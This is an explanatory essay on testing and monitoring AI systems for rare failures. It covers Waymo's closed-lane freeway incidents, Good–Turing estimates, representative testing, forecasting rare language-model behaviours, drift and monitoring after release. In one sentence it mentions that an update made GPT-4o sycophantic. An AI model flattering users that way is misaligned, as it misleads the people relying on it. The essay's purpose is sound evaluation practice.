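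The problem then returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In early November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Another appeared to try to get around police holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

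The injury statistics and these incidents are compatible, partly because Waymo's comparison counts only crashes on surface streets. It leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them for a separate comparison. A car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone doesn't affect the statistics.

A rare situation also has little effect on the average failure rate, even if the system handles it badly. Suppose a car meets a certain type of closure on one freeway trip in 10,000 and drives into it half the time. That is one failure in 20,000 trips, so a tester who watches 1,000 random trips has a 95% chance of never seeing it. But for workers inside such a closure, the relevant failure rate is 50%. The cars also run similar software, so if one drives into a closure, others may do the same.

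By autumn, Waymo had already tried to fix this failure, which it had known about since spring. The incidents also show how hard it is to tell whether a fix works in a situation that cars rarely encounter.

### Estimating how many inputs will be of a new kind

The rule of three gives no limit for kinds of input that nobody has sampled, but testers can estimate how often such inputs will arrive. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If testers have seen $n$ inputs and $f_1$ kinds appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input is of a new kind is

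$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, let $p_i$ be the probability that an input is of kind $i$. The next input is of a new kind if none of the previous $n$ inputs were of its kind, which has probability $\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in those $n$ inputs is $\sum_i n\,p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing this by $n$ gives almost the same sum, with an exponent of $n-1$ instead of $n$.

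Suppose a passport service examines 1,000 logged uploads and finds 12 kinds that appear only once, such as a library card, a boarding pass and a hand over the lens. The chance that the next upload is of a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. By the rule of three, any particular kind missing from the log probably makes up less than 0.3% of uploads. But there may be many such kinds, and together they make up about 1.2%.

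The estimate depends on how people define a kind. If they count each breed of cat separately, they will probably find more kinds that appear only once, and the estimate will rise. The estimate also doesn't show what the new kinds will be or whether the checker will handle them correctly. Most may be harmless, but one could be an object that the checker always accepts.

Fuzzing researchers such as Marcel Böhme use such estimates to decide when to stop a search. They can treat each part of the code that an input reaches as a kind. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and reached 20 parts of the code exactly once, the next input has about a 0.002% chance of reaching new code. If they also count a crash as a new kind and haven't seen one, the same figure is a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

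The formula assumes that all inputs come from the same source, but coverage-guided fuzzers change how they generate inputs in response to earlier tests. The result also applies only to the kinds of inputs that the fuzzer generates, and users may send very different ones.

### Giving each situation a probability

Wiesbrock recommends testing with inputs in the same proportions as in actual use, and gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers would get this figure if they weighted their results by the real proportions.

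In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed doing this for a system's operating conditions as a whole. The modeller lists what can occur, such as signals, weather and people on the track, divides the properties of these things into classes, and gives each class a probability. If three in seven animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, a test case has a one in seven chance of showing a black dog.

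Some conditions depend on others. Skiers, for example, are unlikely in a hot, dry region. Writing down a probability for every combination would be too much work, so the modeller gives only the overall probability of each condition and a simple description of how some conditions affect others. A program calculates the remaining probabilities and draws test cases from the result. Testers can also use the model to reweight tests they have already run.

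Testers have to decide how finely to divide the classes. In conventional testing, the uniformity hypothesis requires a program to handle all members of a class alike. Wiesbrock adapts this for learned models, proposing that testers keep dividing a class until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it. He admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

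The approach also gives a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose a developer wants to show that a checker's error rate is below 1% and expects it to be 0.5%. By the rule of three, 300 tests without an error are enough, but a checker with an error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing all 300. A test that allows some errors needs more cases. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a good checker and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a bad one, the formula that Wiesbrock uses simplifies to

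$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\,(s + s_0)}{p_0 - p}\right)^2, \qquad s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}, \quad s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p$ is the expected error rate and $p_0$ the highest acceptable one. The standard deviations $s$ and $s_0$ describe how much individual test results vary at each rate, and the factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk. The developer needs about 3,100 tests.

Representative tests are a poor way to find rare failures, however. If one upload in 100,000 shows a cat, a sample of 3,100 has only a 3% chance of containing one. Testers also need to try unusual inputs deliberately. When they calculate the overall failure rate, they can weight those results by how rarely such inputs occur in real use. This doesn't account for inputs nobody thought of, because any input missing from the model of expected use has a probability of zero in the calculation.

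### Forecasting behaviour that no test has triggered

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because they may test thousands of questions before users ask millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour at the larger scale. They start with a question's elicitation probability, which is how often the model would show a particular behaviour if asked that question repeatedly. Even when no test question produces the behaviour, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and these differences are useful for prediction.

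A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose developers estimate the elicitation probabilities of 10,000 test questions and find this pattern:

| Elicitation probability above | Share of questions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | Measured |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Extrapolated |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | Extrapolated |

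Each time the probability of producing the behaviour rises by a factor of 100, the share of questions that reach it falls by a factor of ten. If this pattern continues and users ask 10 million questions, about 100 of those questions will each produce the behaviour at least one time in ten, even though the test questions almost never did.

The researchers extrapolate more carefully, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They tested their forecasts in cases where every test question's elicitation probability stayed below a threshold but some later questions exceeded it. In all their settings, their method predicted well how often later questions would exceed the threshold. A simpler method, which assumed that the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, did much worse. It underestimated the highest elicitation probabilities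 only moderately, but this made its estimates of how often questions would exceed the threshold far too low.

The forecast needs good estimates of very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that could supply them without waiting for the rare output to appear. The method searches step by step through the model's internal numbers rather than text, because text is hard to change gradually.

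Like the other methods, forecasting requires the test questions to resemble those that users will ask. The developer also has to choose a behaviour to measure. For instance, a forecast about dangerous chemical instructions would not have helped OpenAI predict that its update to GPT-4o would be sycophantic.

### Attackers, changing inputs and new versions

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If a checker always accepts one particular forgery, an attacker who knows this will use it, however rare it was in the tests. An attacker who doesn't know of such a forgery can still try repeatedly. If the failure rate is at the 0.3% limit from the 1,000 passed tests, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is $1 - 0.997^{1000}$, or about 95%. Testers should therefore also measure how much time, money and knowledge an attacker needs to find a forgery that works.

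The mixture of inputs can also change without an attack on the checker. Engineers call this drift. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 0.1% of ordinary forgeries and 20% of a new AI-generated kind. If the new kind makes up one forgery in 1,000, the false accept rate is 0.12%. If a cheap online service raises the new kind's share to 5%, the rate rises to about 1.1%, although the checker hasn't changed. Testers can predict such changes if they know the failure rate for each kind of forgery, but not from the overall rate alone.

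After a model update, the old test results describe a program that is no longer in use. Running the same 1,000 forgeries again shows whether the new version still rejects them. A fresh sample gives better evidence, because the developer may have trained the new version on some of the old forgeries or adjusted it until it passed.

Waymo's figures have a related limitation because they combine miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo combines them because separating them by version would leave too few miles for each. The combined record shows the effect of the service so far, but is weaker evidence about a version released last week. Waymo uses separate tests to approve each new version.

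Even an update meant to fix a known failure may not work. US regulators are investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix.

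### What does monitoring after release add?

Monitoring gives testers real inputs in their real proportions, and far more of them than they could collect beforehand. It can reveal kinds of input that nobody expected, and it continues as the inputs and the software change.

A traveller whose genuine passport the checker refuses will probably complain, but someone who gets through with a forgery won't, so the passport service has to recheck a random sample of accepted documents, using experts or the passport's chip. If it rechecks 300 a week and finds no mistakes, it can conclude that at most about 1% of accepted documents are forgeries after one week, and at most about 0.1% after ten, as long as neither the checker nor the mixture of documents changes. The false accept rate, which is the share of forgeries that the checker accepts, could be much higher, because most accepted documents are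 genuine. If only one applicant in 1,000 presents a forgery, even a checker that accepts every forgery could pass this test.

The service can also repeat the Good–Turing estimate each week. If the estimated chance of a new kind rises from 1.2% to 3%, the uploads may have changed, and someone should examine the kinds that appeared only once. An automatic detector can help choose which uploads to check, though most of its alarms will be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. After each software update, the service should start a separate count, so that results from the old version don't hide new mistakes.

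Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the results. Waymo stopped its freeway rides twice in 2026, and Rivers reports that the company's remedy for now is to keep its cars off freeways. This limits the cars to conditions where Waymo has better evidence, and it works immediately, whereas a software repair needs further tests.

Those tests require many new examples. Even if each of the 13 incidents from spring happened at a different closure, and the repaired software handled all 13 correctly, engineers could be 95% confident only that its failure rate at such closures was below about 21%. That figure is optimistic, because engineers would probably have used the same closures to develop the repair. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the software would have to handle about 300 new closures without a mistake. Engineers can create many of these in simulation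 or on a test track, but only for the kinds of closure that somebody has recorded or imagined.
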